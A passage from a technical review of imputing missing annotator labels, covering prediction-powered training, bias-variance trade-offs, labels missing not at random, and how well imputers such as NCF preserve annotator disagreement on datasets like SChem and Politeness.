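Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, and $L_n$ is its average loss on the $n$ real labels. $L_N^f$ is its average loss on $N$ other items with imputed labels. $L_n^f$ is its average loss on the $n$ labelled items when the imputer's predictions replace the real labels.

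If both groups of items come from the same population, $L_N^f$ and $L_n^f$ have the same expected value for any fixed classifier, so adding their difference doesn't change the expected loss. It can still reduce the variance. If the labelled sample contains unusually many insults, both $L_n$ and $L_n^f$ will reflect that, and subtracting one from the other removes some of the distortion.

Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, proved that the gradients of this loss are also unbiased when the imputer stays fixed during training. They derived the weight that minimizes an upper bound on the gradients' variance:

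$$\lambda^*=\frac{1}{1+n/N}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

The variance of the gradient from one real label is at most $\sigma^2$, and $\sigma_e^2$ bounds the variance of the change in that gradient when an imputed label replaces the real one. With a perfect imputer and many more imputed labels than real ones, $\lambda^*$ is close to 1. If the two variances are equal, it is about one half. Developers rarely know either variance, so Shoham and colleagues adjust the weight during training.

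Their main concern is an imputer that performs badly on a minority group. In ordinary training on a mixture of real and imputed labels, the many wrong labels for that group outweigh the few right ones. The corrected loss stays unbiased for the whole population, including the minority, but if the real labels cover only three comments about that group, the correction for it is very noisy. A single weight also cannot suit both groups the imputer predicts well and groups it predicts badly. Song and colleagues describe variants in which the weight varies by group.

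### Accepting some bias to reduce variance

Unbiased methods have a limitation that no number of imputed labels can remove. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, present a training method that accepts some bias in return for lower variance. At each step it combines three average gradients. Real labels on the labelled items get weight $a$, imputed labels on the other items get weight $b$, and imputed labels on the labelled items get the remaining $1-a-b$. The expected squared error of the combination is

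$$V(a,b)=(1-a)^2B^2+\frac{(1-a-b)^2\sigma_f^2+a^2\sigma^2+2a(1-a-b)C}{n}+\frac{b^2\sigma_f^2}{N}.$$

$B$ is now the size of the difference between the average gradients with imputed and real labels. The variance of a single gradient is $\sigma^2$ with a real label and $\sigma_f^2$ with an imputed one, and $C$ is the covariance between the two gradients for the same item. If we estimate Chloe's rate using half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is the current estimate minus the label, so $B$ is the imputer's bias and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, as before.

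The limit on unbiased methods follows from this formula. Setting $a=1$ removes the bias, and an unlimited supply of imputed labels removes the last term. What remains is

$$\frac{\sigma^2-2bC+b^2\sigma_f^2}{n},$$

which is smallest at $b=C/\sigma_f^2$, where it equals $S/n$ with $S=\sigma^2-C^2/\sigma_f^2$. Unless the real and imputed gradients are perfectly correlated, $S$ is positive. Halving this minimum error then requires twice as many real labels, however many imputed ones are available.

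If $a$ can vary too, the best weight and the resulting error, again with unlimited imputed labels, are

$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n},\qquad V^*=a^*\,\frac{S}{n}.$$

Suppose $B=0.1$, Chloe has labelled 20 comments, and the imputed labels are uncorrelated with hers. Then $S/n$ is 0.0125 and $a^*$ is $0.01/0.0225$, or 0.44. The squared error falls to 0.0056, compared with 0.0125 for her labels alone and 0.01 for the imputed labels alone. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

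| Real labels | Imputer's bias | Error, real labels only | Error, imputed labels only | Best weight on real labels | Error, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.0125 | 0.0004 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.0100 | 0.44 | 0.0056 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.0125 | 0.0400 | 0.76 | 0.0095 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.0013 | 0.0004 | 0.24 | 0.0003 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.0013 | 0.0100 | 0.89 | 0.0011 |
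| 200 | 0.20 | 0.0013 | 0.0400 | 0.97 | 0.0012 |

With 200 real labels and a bias of 0.1 or more, even the best mixture is only slightly better than the real labels alone. Imputed labels help more when they are correlated with Chloe's. If the correlation were 0.8, the error with 20 labels and a bias of 0.1 would fall to 0.0031, compared with 0.0045 for the best unbiased method.

These figures assume that the developer knows $B$. With 20 labels and uncorrelated predictions, an estimate of the bias has a standard error of about 0.16, which is larger than the bias of 0.1 in the example. Mani and colleagues cite earlier research which found that methods for combining biased and unbiased estimates do poorly when the bias is around $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.22 for 20 labels. So the weight is hardest to choose when a good choice would help most.

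Frankel and colleagues mainly address this by adjusting both weights during training. They prove that the average error approaches that of the best fixed pair of weights, and in their experiments with language models, the method did better than unbiased methods. The proof assumes that every training step draws fresh labelled examples from the population, but a project with a few thousand labels has to reuse the same examples many times.

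### Imputers that learn from the same labels

Most of the imputers in the previous section learn from the annotation matrix that they then complete. Suppose Chloe marked 12 of her 20 comments as offensive, and an imputer with no other information marks 60% of the next 1,000 as offensive. The completed dataset then has 612 offensive labels out of 1,020, which is still 60%. If her true rate is 50%, the imputed labels repeat the sampling error of the first 20. Treating all 1,020 labels as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, but the real uncertainty is still about 11 points.

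Von Hippel (2016), in *Regression with missing Ys*, gives a general version of this argument. Let $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to label $y$ for item $x$. Statisticians judge parameters by the probability they give to the observed data. For an item whose label is missing, every possible label has to count, and these probabilities add up to one:

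$$\sum_y p(y\mid x,\theta)=1 .$$

The total is the same for every $\theta$, so the item provides no evidence for one set of parameters over another. This holds if the labels are missing at random and the inputs are complete. Von Hippel therefore recommends deleting imputed labels before the final analysis, which amounts to masked training for an annotation matrix.

Imputed labels can make the estimates worse if they contain random draws. In the most extreme case von Hippel simulated, half of the values were missing, there were only two rounds of random imputation, and there was almost no outside information. In that case, estimates that left out the imputed labels were typically 22% closer to the truth.

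### What happens when a classifier trains on its own predictions

Filling in labels during training is the extreme case, because the imputer and the classifier are the same model. Suppose it gives probability $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$ to the label "offensive", where $m$ is its score for the comment. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m}=p-y .$$

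Frankel and colleagues use the same formula for choices between two responses. If the target $y$ is set to the model's own probability $p$ and held fixed for that step, the gradient is zero, so the model learns nothing from the comment.

Suppose a classifier has finished masked training, so the gradient of $L_{\text{masked}}$ is zero. If we fill in the missing labels with the classifier's own probabilities, the gradient of $L_{\text{imputed}}$ is also zero. The gradient of the loss on the completed dataset is a weighted average of these two gradients, so further training doesn't change the classifier.

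Hard labels do change the model. If $p$ is 0.6 and the model fills in a 1, the gradient is $-0.4$, and training raises the score. The next prediction might be 0.65, then 0.7, without any new evidence about the comment. If Chloe would have said "not offensive", the model becomes more confident in a mistake. Shoham and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and it is one reason they keep the imputer fixed.

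Training on hard labels can also change predictions for other comments, because the classifier uses the same weights for every comment. This can help if comments fall into clear groups whose members nearly all deserve the same label. A few real labels then show which label each group should get, and the unlabelled comments show where the group's edges are. Su, Zhou and Huang (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration* that gains from unlabelled inputs alone generally depend on some structure of this kind. Comments that people disagree about are unlikely to form such groups.

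### Where new information can come from

For imputation to help, the imputer usually has to use information that the classifier would not learn from the real labels by itself, such as other annotators' judgements. Suppose four people with tastes similar to Chloe's have marked an obscure joke as offensive. A text classifier may not recognise the joke as offensive, but an imputer that compares annotators can predict Chloe's label and give the classifier an extra example in her column.

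Von Hippel tested how informative such outside evidence must be. The simulations added a variable that was correlated with the missing label but not part of the final model, much as another annotator's label would be. With ten rounds of imputation, keeping the imputed labels became worthwhile at a correlation of about 0.5. The threshold rose to about 0.6 with five rounds and 0.7 with two. These thresholds may be optimistic, because the extra variable had no missing values. In an annotation matrix, most of each annotator's labels are missing, and two annotators with similar tastes may have no items in common. Masked training with a shared encoder, as in Davani and colleagues' Multitask, already uses the other annotators' labels, so imputation has less to add.

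Item text also adds information for an imputer that would otherwise use only the table of labels. But if the final classifier takes the same text as input and learns from the same labels, an imputer of the same design adds no new information.

Third, imputed labels could give the classifier a better prior, meaning better expectations before it sees any of the annotator's labels. A language model has learned from a huge amount of text which phrases people tend to find rude. A small classifier with 99 labels per annotator cannot learn this from its own data. Training it on the language model's predictions can pass on that knowledge, as can starting from a pretrained text encoder.

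Su and colleagues give a precise condition for when AI labels contain new information. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the real label and $\tilde Y$ the AI label. They compare two averages:

$$f^*(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x],\qquad \mu^*(x,\tilde y)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x,\tilde Y=\tilde y].$$

If $Y$ and $\tilde Y$ are independent given the input, the two averages are equal and the AI label adds nothing. If the averages differ, the AI label can help even when it is badly biased. For example, if the AI answers 3 whenever Chloe would answer 1, those answers are wrong, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can recover her label.

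Their method therefore calibrates the AI labels by learning from the real labels how to predict $y$ from $x$ and $\tilde y$. It then trains the final model on a weighted mixture of real and calibrated labels. Su and colleagues prove that this can achieve a lower worst-case error than any method without the extra AI labels, if the conversion from $x$ and $\tilde y$ to $y$ is smooth enough compared with $f^*$ and the AI labels greatly outnumber the real ones. Otherwise, ordinary training on the real labels may be just as good. They suggest choosing the weight with a separate set of real labels and allowing a weight of zero on the AI labels.

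### Correcting an imputer without using its own training labels

Prediction-powered methods usually assume that the imputer was trained on data separate from the labelled items, and *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) makes this the only condition on the predictor. An imputer fitted to the labelled items makes smaller errors on them than on other items, so the correction underestimates the imputer's bias. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and on housing-price data it made their confidence intervals too narrow.

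The worst case is an imputer that has memorized the real labels, as a factorization with more factors than labels could. Its predictions on the labelled items are then identical to the real labels, so $L_n^f=L_n$. With $\lambda=1$, the corrected loss becomes

$$L_n+L_N^f-L_n=L_N^f .$$

The real labels have dropped out entirely, and the classifier trains on imputed labels with no correction at all.

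Fisch and colleagues solve this problem for matrices with CollabEval, which estimates a new AI model's average score over a set of test prompts. Their matrix has one row per model and one column per prompt, and each cell holds the score of that model's response. Older models have scores for most prompts, while each new model has been tested on only a small fraction.

CollabEval divides the tested prompts into several groups, called folds. It hides the new models' scores on one fold, completes the matrix from the remaining scores, and compares its predictions with the hidden scores. It repeats this for every fold, so that each real score is eventually compared with a prediction made without it. The final estimate for model $i$ is

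$$\hat\theta_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat Y_{ij}+\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\in J_i}(S_{ij}-\hat Y_{ij}),$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts, $J_i$ is the set of $n_i$ prompts on which the model has real scores $S_{ij}$, and $\hat Y_{ij}$ is a prediction. For a prompt with a real score, $\hat Y_{ij}$ comes from the round that hid it. For the others, it is the average over all rounds.

The guarantees don't require the matrix to have low rank. If the predictions are poor, the estimate is about as uncertain as one from the real scores alone. When only a small share of the cells was filled, CollabEval's confidence intervals on five benchmarks were on average more than 20% narrower than those from the real scores alone. With about 45% of the scores, CollabEval was as precise as a plain average with 60%. Completing the matrix without the correction sometimes gave larger errors than not imputing.

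The same procedure could estimate how often an annotator would call comments offensive. It would probably help less in most annotation projects, which have no equivalent of the older models with nearly complete rows. CollabEval also assumes that the choice of which cells to fill doesn't depend on the prompts. It estimates averages, so it doesn't produce individual labels that are safe to use as training targets.

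### When the missing labels differ from the observed ones

Suppose an annotator is assigned 100 comments and would find 30 of them offensive. Reading those 30 is unpleasant, so the annotator skips half of them. The dataset then contains 85 labels, of which 15, or 17.6%, are "offensive". An imputer with no other information fills the 15 gaps at the same rate, so about 18% of the completed labels are "offensive" instead of 30%. If it fills every gap with the more probable label, the share falls to 15%.

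Even with 100,000 comments of this kind, the estimate would still be about 18%, but it would appear much more precise. Masked training is not safe either, because it uses the same 85 labels. In Song and colleagues' experiments with labels missing not at random, every method they tried was biased, including analyzing the real labels alone.

An imputer trained on other data can reduce the error. Suppose it recognizes two thirds of the offensive comments, whether or not the annotator skipped them, and has no false positives. It marks 20 of the 100 comments as offensive. Among the 85 labelled comments, it misses 5 of the 15 offensive ones, so the correction adds $5/85$, or 5.9 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 26%, which is much closer to the true 30%. It is still too low because the correction measures the imputer's mistakes only on comments the annotator chose to label.

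A full repair is possible if something visible predicts which labels are missing. Asiyabi, Molina-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *StruMPL*, train a model to estimate forest biomass from satellite data. Their field measurements underrepresent dense forest, partly because surveyors avoid places that are hard to reach. The model trains on the adjusted target

$$\tilde y=\mu+\frac{R}{\pi}(y-\mu),$$

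where $\mu$ is an imputed value, $R$ is 1 if a real label exists and 0 if not, and $\pi$ is the estimated probability of having a label.

In the offensive-comment example, suppose that all 30 offensive comments contain a slur and none of the others do. Comments with slurs then have $\pi=0.5$, and the rest have $\pi=1$. If the imputer predicts 0.18 for everything, each labelled comment with a slur gets the target $0.18+2\times0.82=1.82$, and each skipped one gets 0.18. These targets average to 1, the correct value. The other 70 comments get the target 0, so the overall rate is 30%.

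If nothing in the text distinguishes the skipped comments, every comment appears to have the same 85% chance of being labeled, and the adjusted targets again average 17.6%. Asiyabi and colleagues acknowledge that their satellite data only partly explain which places lack measurements, but assume they explain enough. In Spanish forests, the adjustment reduced the bias for high-biomass areas by about 54%.

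These weights become unstable when the matrix is sparse. A filled cell that had a 1% chance of being filled gets a weight of 100, so a few labels can dominate the loss. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, avoid the weights by jointly fitting one factorization that predicts the ratings and another that predicts which cells are filled. The two can share some factors, so the pattern of missing cells can help estimate each person's factors, much as the lists of rated films did for Salakhutdinov and Mnih. The method relies on both tables having low rank and on choosing the number of shared factors well.

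*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cell can sometimes be recovered even if it had no chance of being filled. To predict an annotator's label for an item, the method finds other annotators who labelled both that item and some of the items the first annotator labelled. It computes a weighted combination of their labels that reproduces the first annotator's labels on the shared items, then applies the same weights to their labels for the target item. In the earlier example, annotator 1's ratings of A and B were twice annotator 2's, so annotator 1's predicted rating of C is twice annotator 2's, or 4.

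This depends on an assumption that no one can test with the observed labels. Whether a label is missing can depend on the factors that explain people's ratings, but not on anything else that affects the label. If annotator 1 skipped item C because it mocks a particular town, and no factor represents that town, the assumption fails and the prediction of 4 is wrong. The method also needs annotators who labeled enough of the same items. In a matrix as sparse as Politeness, many gaps would have no such annotator to predict from.

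Developers who know how the missing labels differ from the observed ones can also adjust the imputed values. Von Hippel gives the example of people who don't report their body weight. If they are probably heavier than similar people who do, one could add ten pounds to each imputed weight. But the right adjustment is rarely known, and a wrong one can make the estimates worse.

### Why findings about missing inputs do not carry over

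Most research on imputation for prediction concerns missing inputs, such as a blood test that a hospital didn't perform. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for Prediction*, found that better imputation of inputs often adds little. They deleted 20% or 50% of the input values at random from 19 datasets, filled the gaps with four methods, ranging from column averages to an elaborate method based on random forests, and trained three kinds of model on the completed data. More accurate imputation helped the weaker models somewhat, but XGBoost, the strongest, barely benefited. Imputation accuracy mattered even less when the models also received missingness indicators, which are extra inputs that record which values were missing.

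Earlier theory explains why crude imputed values can be enough for good predictions. If every missing blood test gets the average result, a flexible model can learn to treat that exact number as a code for "not tested" and rely on the other inputs. With enough data, this works for almost any fixed rule for filling the gaps, whatever the reason the values are missing. According to *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026), this may be why inputs need to be missing at random for reliable estimates of a model's parameters, but not for reliable predictions.

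Knowing that a value is missing is sometimes even more useful than knowing the value. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) gives an example in which the outcome is $X$ plus noise when $X$ is observed and $3X$ plus noise when it is missing. No imputation method works here unless the model also receives an indicator of which values were missing.

Missing labels are different because the imputed value becomes the answer that the model learns to give. Suppose people would give a certain kind of request 20 points on the 25-point Politeness scale, and someone fills every gap with 12. Only 2.3% of the cells hold real labels, so a model trained with squared error learns to predict

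$$0.023\times20+0.977\times12\approx12.2 .$$

A more flexible model would fit this wrong answer more closely. The closest equivalent of a missingness indicator is masked training, which uses the record of missing labels to exclude those cells from the loss.

One could also treat the label as another column of the input table and fill in all the missing entries at once. In *Classification with Low Rank and Missing Data*, Hazan, Livni and Mansour (2015) use an example in which the last row has no label to show that this can fail even when the completion is optimal by its own criterion.

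| Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ? | 1 | ? | 1 |
| ? | −1 | ? | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | ? | 1 | ? | ? |

The lowest possible rank for a completion of this table is two, and several completions achieve it. One of them fills the first and last rows with 1s and the second with −1s, which gives the last row the sensible label 1. Another fills inputs 1 and 3 with 1s and inputs 2 and 4 with −1s throughout. All four rows then have identical inputs, so the missing label can take any value without raising the rank. Minimizing rank alone therefore does not favor the useful completion, and adding more rows of the same kind would not change that.

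Completion can also be unnecessary. Hazan and colleagues describe French and Chinese viewers who have reviewed entirely different films. It is impossible to infer from these reviews what the French viewers would think of the Chinese viewers' films, but a single linear classifier can still make predictions for both groups if it treats every missing review as a zero. The zeros are harmless as inputs, but a model trained on them as labels would learn that each group is indifferent to the other's films.

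## How completed datasets differ from the original labels

The missing labels were never collected, so researchers cannot check each imputed label against a real one. They can compare the completed dataset with the labels that people did give, and Lowmanstone and colleagues appear to have been the first to do so in detail, in their 2023 paper. They completed six datasets with three of the imputers described earlier: kernel matrix factorization, neural collaborative filtering (NCF) and Multitask.

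| Dataset | Judgement | Items | Annotators | Labels per item | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SChem | how widely people hold a moral belief | 400 | 100 | 50 | 0 to 4 |
| SChem5Labels | the same | 8,007 | 102 | 5 | 0 to 4 |
| SBIC | offensiveness | 45,223 | 304 | 3 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| GHC | hate speech | 27,538 | 18 | 3–4 | 0 or 1 |
| Sentiment | positive or negative tone | 14,070 | 1,481 | 4–5 | −2 to 2 |
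| Politeness | politeness | 4,338 | 219 | 5 | 1 to 25 |

Both SChem sets come from a collection of rules of thumb about how people should behave. Annotators estimated how much of the world's population would agree with each rule, so their labels are guesses about other people's views rather than their own moral views.

### Errors on hidden labels

The first measure is the error on held-out labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues hid 5% of the real labels, had each imputer predict them from the rest, and calculated the RMSE. They picked the hidden labels to cover many items and annotators.

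| Dataset | Multitask | NCF | Kernel factorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SChem | 0.71 or more | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| SChem5Labels | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| SBIC | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| GHC | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Sentiment | 1.14 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Politeness | 4.41 | 3.69 | 4.39 |

The rows have different scales. NCF's error of 3.69 on Politeness is 15% of the range of scores, about the same proportion as its error of 0.63 on SChem. SBIC's errors are probably on a scale from 0 to 2, because *annotation-imputation*, the code Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues released with the study, doubles SBIC's labels to remove the half steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, SBIC's error of 0.90 would be close to the worst possible.

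Multitask had the lowest error only on GHC and SBIC, the two datasets with the most labels per annotator (roughly 5,000 and 450). This fits the earlier point that each annotator's output layer needs a fair number of labels. But the lead on SBIC is only 0.01, and Lowmanstone and colleagues ran NCF and Multitask once each, so that difference could easily be chance.

A more serious gap is the lack of a simple baseline, such as predicting each item's average label for every annotator. The paper gives full label counts for five SChem statements, which allow a rough check. On those five, people's labels differ from the statement's average by about 0.62 (again as a root mean square), so predicting the average would have done about as well there as NCF did on the whole dataset. Five statements are too few to be conclusive, but they give no sign that NCF learned much about individual annotators.

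### Less variance, but not always less disagreement

The next two measures describe how much an item's labels differ from one another. The variance is the average squared distance of the labels from their mean. The disagreement rate is the share of labels that differ from the item's most common label. Lowmanstone and colleagues calculated both before and after using NCF to fill in the missing labels.

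Variance fell on all six datasets. It fell by an average of 7.0 on Politeness, 0.31 on Sentiment, 0.09 on SChem5Labels, 0.04 on SBIC and 0.004 on GHC. The Politeness figure is large partly because variance is in squared units and its scale has 25 points.

A consistent fall in variance means that the imputed labels vary too little. Having few original labels cannot explain it. With five labels, dividing by the number of labels gives on average only 80% of the true variance, so completing the row with accurate predictions for a hundred more people would raise the figure. Dividing by one less than the number of labels corrects for this, and the figure would then stay the same on average.

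The disagreement rate fell by 11 percentage points on Sentiment, 6 on SChem5Labels and 0.6 on GHC, but rose by 4 on SBIC and 18 on Politeness. The rate can rise even when ratings move closer together, as they did on Politeness, because it depends strongly on the number of labels. If a large population splits evenly between four neighbouring scores, 75% of people disagree with any one of them. Among five people drawn at random, two or three will usually share a score by chance, so the average disagreement rate is only about 50%. A perfect imputer would therefore raise the rate by 25 points on such an item, so the rise on Politeness is not evidence that NCF exaggerated disagreement.

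How much the lost variance matters depends on how much of it was error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) used a statistical model to separate several sources of variation in VariErr NLI, a language-inference dataset. Some annotators were consistently stricter than others when judging other people's labels, and certain pairs consistently agreed or disagreed. Much of the disagreement therefore came from stable differences between people, which an imputer of individual labels is supposed to preserve.

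Matching the variance would not be enough either. An imputer can get an item's soft label right but the individual labels wrong, as with Chloe and Ema in the opening example, and only measuring the error on hidden labels can reveal this.

Lowmanstone and colleagues also used principal component analysis to plot the items in each dataset along the two directions in which the rows differ most. The plots of the completed datasets looked very different between imputers. Comparing them with the plot of the original data is less useful, because the method needs a number in every cell and the researchers filled the empty ones with 10s. In SBIC, about 301 of the 304 numbers in each row are 10s, so the original plot mostly shows which annotators labelled which items.

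### How far the soft labels moved

To compare soft labels, Lowmanstone and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\hat p_y$ is the share of original labels with value $y$ and $q_y$ the share after completion, then

$$D(\hat p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y \hat p_y\ln\frac{\hat p_y}{q_y}.$$

The divergence is zero if the shares are identical and grows when completion makes an originally common label rare. For instance, going from a 60/40 split to 80/20 gives a divergence of 0.10.

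On SChem5Labels, the average divergence was 0.23 for NCF and 0.29 and 0.32 for the other two imputers. On SBIC, Multitask came closest to the original labels at 0.31, followed by NCF at 0.41 and kernel factorization at 0.47. Lowmanstone and colleagues report that kernel factorization was closest on Sentiment. They conclude that NCF preserved soft labels best overall because it always ranked first or second.

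An original soft label from three to five people is only a rough estimate of the population's view. If half of a population would call a comment offensive, the share among five random annotators has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/5}$, or 0.22. With three annotators it is 0.29. An imputer that exactly reproduced the annotators' shares would have zero divergence from the original label but could still be far from the population's view. An imputer that perfectly predicted the population's view would diverge from the original label wherever that label contained sampling error.

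We can estimate how large that charge would be. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, uses a standard result about entropy $H$, a measure of how evenly labels are spread over the options. A few labels make opinion look more uniform than it is, and the average shortfall in entropy equals the expected divergence between the sample's shares $\hat p$ and the true shares $p$:

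$$\mathbb E\big[D(\hat p\,\|\,p)\big]=H(p)-\mathbb E\big[H(\hat p)\big]\approx\frac{K-1}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $K$ the number of options that people really use for the item. With five labels and three options in use, the expected divergence is about 0.2, nearly as much as NCF's average on SChem5Labels. With three labels it is about 0.17 for two options and 0.33 for three, against the 0.31 to 0.47 on SBIC. The approximation is crude for such small samples, and items on which everyone agrees would have almost no divergence. Still, sampling error in the original labels could account for a good part of these averages.

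Inoshita estimated how often even an ideal classifier must disagree with a randomly chosen annotator of GoEmotions, where posts have about 3.4 annotators each. With seven emotion classes, the result ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the method used to estimate, from the same labels, the share of annotators who would choose each class.

Some of the changes are too large to be corrections. One Politeness request asks an editor why they removed an article, and NCF's completed row for it has a divergence of 3.50. The maximum for five real labels among 219 is $\ln(219/5)=3.78$, which occurs when no imputed label matches a real one. The scores that the five raters chose are therefore rare in the completed row, and if that row were right, such a sample would be extraordinarily unlikely.

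### A fairer test on SChem

SChem is the only one of the six datasets with enough labels per item for a fair comparison. With 50 labels, the standard error of a share near one half is 0.07. SChem's items are unusually contested, which makes them a good test of whether an imputer preserves disagreement. The dataset is also easy to impute, because half of its cells are filled and the average annotator gave 200 labels.

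The imputed labels can be separated from the real ones for the five statements printed in full. Each statement has 50 labels before completion and 100 after. No rating has a lower count after completion, as expected if NCF's predictions were added to the real labels. Subtracting the real labels leaves the 50 that NCF supplied. The table lists the number of real or imputed labels at each rating from 0 to 4.

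| Rule of thumb, paraphrased | Real labels (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) | Imputed labels (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Families can be expected to clash with in-laws | 0, 9, 38, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 47, 2, 0 |
| Signing a child up for classes without permission is hurtful | 0, 7, 27, 14, 2 | 0, 0, 40, 10, 0 |
| It's fine to like powdered milk | 0, 1, 8, 26, 15 | 0, 0, 0, 38, 12 |
| Finding proof of suspected cheating is good | 0, 0, 8, 32, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 46, 4 |
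| People shouldn't betray those close to them | 0, 0, 0, 22, 28 | 0, 0, 0, 25, 25 |

NCF reproduced the nearly even split on the last statement but lost most of the rarer opinions on the others. For example, nine people rated the powdered-milk rule 1 or 2, but none of the 50 imputed annotators did. Over the five statements, the average variance is 0.38 for the real labels and 0.15 for the imputed ones.

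It is unlikely that the 50 people who didn't rate a statement just happened to be more alike than the 50 who did. For the in-law rule, the completed row contains ten ratings of 1, nine of them from people who actually rated the statement. If the raters and non-raters were random halves of the same group, there would be a less than 1% chance of at least nine of the ten falling among the raters. The first four statements all lean the same way, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

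The published divergences understate this loss on SChem because half of each completed row consists of the real labels it is compared with. For the in-law rule, the divergence from the real labels is 0.03 for the completed row but 0.26 for the imputed labels alone. In the sparser datasets, real labels make up too little of each row to lower the divergence much.

A cleaner test would hide some annotators' labels for each item, complete the matrix without them, and compare the imputed labels with the hidden ones. Inoshita similarly splits each item's annotators into two groups, so that no label is used both to make an estimate and to evaluate it. On SChem, each group would still have 25 people.

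### Predicting a distribution for each gap

Much of the lost variance comes from filling each cell with a single best guess. An imputer can avoid this by predicting a probability for every possible label, as Multitask does before its output is reduced to one label.

Singh and colleagues designed the Marformer, published in October 2026, to make such predictions. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, but works on a table of ratings instead of a sequence of words. Each rating, item, judge and criterion has its own list of numbers. Over eight layers, the network updates the list for a missing rating with information from related ratings, such as those of the same item or by the same judge. The last layer turns four of the numbers into probabilities for the four points of the rating scale.

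The Marformer learns from artificial gaps, the hidden 15% of observed ratings mentioned earlier. Singh and colleagues keep drawing a new random 15%, so the same rating is sometimes a clue and sometimes a target. Write $r$ for the set of observed ratings, $s$ for those left visible and $x_i$ for the value of rating $i$. Training minimizes the average of

$$\sum_{i\in r\setminus s}-\ln p_\theta(x_i\mid x_s)$$

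over many random choices of $s$, plus a small penalty for failing to reproduce the visible ratings. The method is a form of masked training, with the difference that the network also receives other people's ratings as input.

Each term in the sum is the cross-entropy loss described earlier, also called log-loss. Reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected log-loss.

Drawing every missing label separately from these probabilities can still go wrong. If a group of annotators would all give the same label, either 0 or 4, but nobody knows which, separate draws will produce an even split that could never occur. Singh and colleagues suggest drawing one label, treating it as observed, updating the other predictions, and then drawing the next. Repeating the procedure gives several completed tables, and the differences between them show how uncertain a result such as an average rating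 is.

Singh and colleagues tested the Marformer on LLM-Rubric, a set of 225 conversations in which people sought information from an AI system. Up to three of 24 human judges rated each conversation from 1 to 4 on nine criteria, such as naturalness and the quality of citations. The language model GPT-4o-mini also rated every conversation and gave a probability for each score. For 25 test conversations, Singh and colleagues hid all 666 human ratings and left GPT-4o-mini's ratings visible.

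After training on 175 other conversations, the Marformer had an average log-loss of 1.007, where lower is better. A generative model that describes each judge as a mixture of a few typical judges had a log-loss of 1.093. The simplest baseline, which predicts how often each judge gives each score on each criterion regardless of the conversation, had 1.112. The Marformer therefore gave the correct rating a geometric mean probability of about 37% ($e^{-1.007}$), compared with 34% for the generative model, 33% for the baseline and 25% for guessing evenly among the four scores.

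The Marformer's lead also depends on having enough data. With only ten training conversations, its log-loss was 1.95, much worse than the 1.39 from giving every rating equal probability, because it gave some of the correct ratings very low probabilities. The generative model and the baseline both scored close to 1.39. With 50 conversations, the Marformer did better than the generative model, with a log-loss of 1.12 compared with 1.20. The test set is also small. Its 666 ratings come from only 74 judge-conversation pairs, and the nine ratings in each pair are hardly independent.

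A lead of 0.105 over the baseline implies little individual signal beyond each judge's habits. The baseline already includes how harsh each judge generally is, and on which criteria. The remaining gain comes from information about the particular conversation, mainly the language model's ratings, and part of it must reflect differences in quality that any judge would notice. What the Marformer learned about how a particular judge would react to a particular conversation therefore probably accounts for less than the full 0.105. An imputer may be able to learn more from an ordinary annotation matrix, where it could also see how a few other people had rated the same item, because the test hid every human rating of the conversation.

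## Experiments that complete the dataset first and then use it

The most direct way to test imputation is to fill every empty cell, use the completed dataset, and compare the results with those from the real labels alone. Jung and Lease did this in 2012, using the completed dataset in a vote. In 2023, Lowmanstone and colleagues used completed datasets to train classifiers and to prompt language models.

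### Voting on a completed matrix

Jung and Lease used judgements from 762 workers to label each document as relevant or not. The workers had filled only 0.6% of the worker-by-document matrix. Jung and Lease completed it with probabilistic matrix factorization and took a majority vote of the predicted judgements for each document. They then checked the resulting labels against expert judgements of 1,000 documents. Half of these were relevant, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

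The vote on the completed matrix had an accuracy of 0.643, compared with 0.603 for a majority vote on the real labels. But expectation–maximization (EM), which does not impute missing labels, reached 0.644 on the real labels.

EM estimates how reliable the workers are and which documents are relevant at the same time. It can start from the majority votes. Treating those as correct for the moment, it works out how often each worker says "relevant" about relevant documents and about irrelevant ones. It uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each document is relevant, and then repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. If $\pi$ is the share of relevant documents, the odds that document $i$ is relevant are

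$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{j}\frac{P(y_{ij}\mid \text{relevant})}{P(y_{ij}\mid \text{irrelevant})},$$

where the product covers only the workers who judged that document. Take a lenient worker who says "relevant" about 90% of relevant documents and 30% of irrelevant ones. A "relevant" from this worker triples the odds, and an "irrelevant" divides them by seven. A worker who says "relevant" 80% of the time regardless of the document has no effect on the odds.

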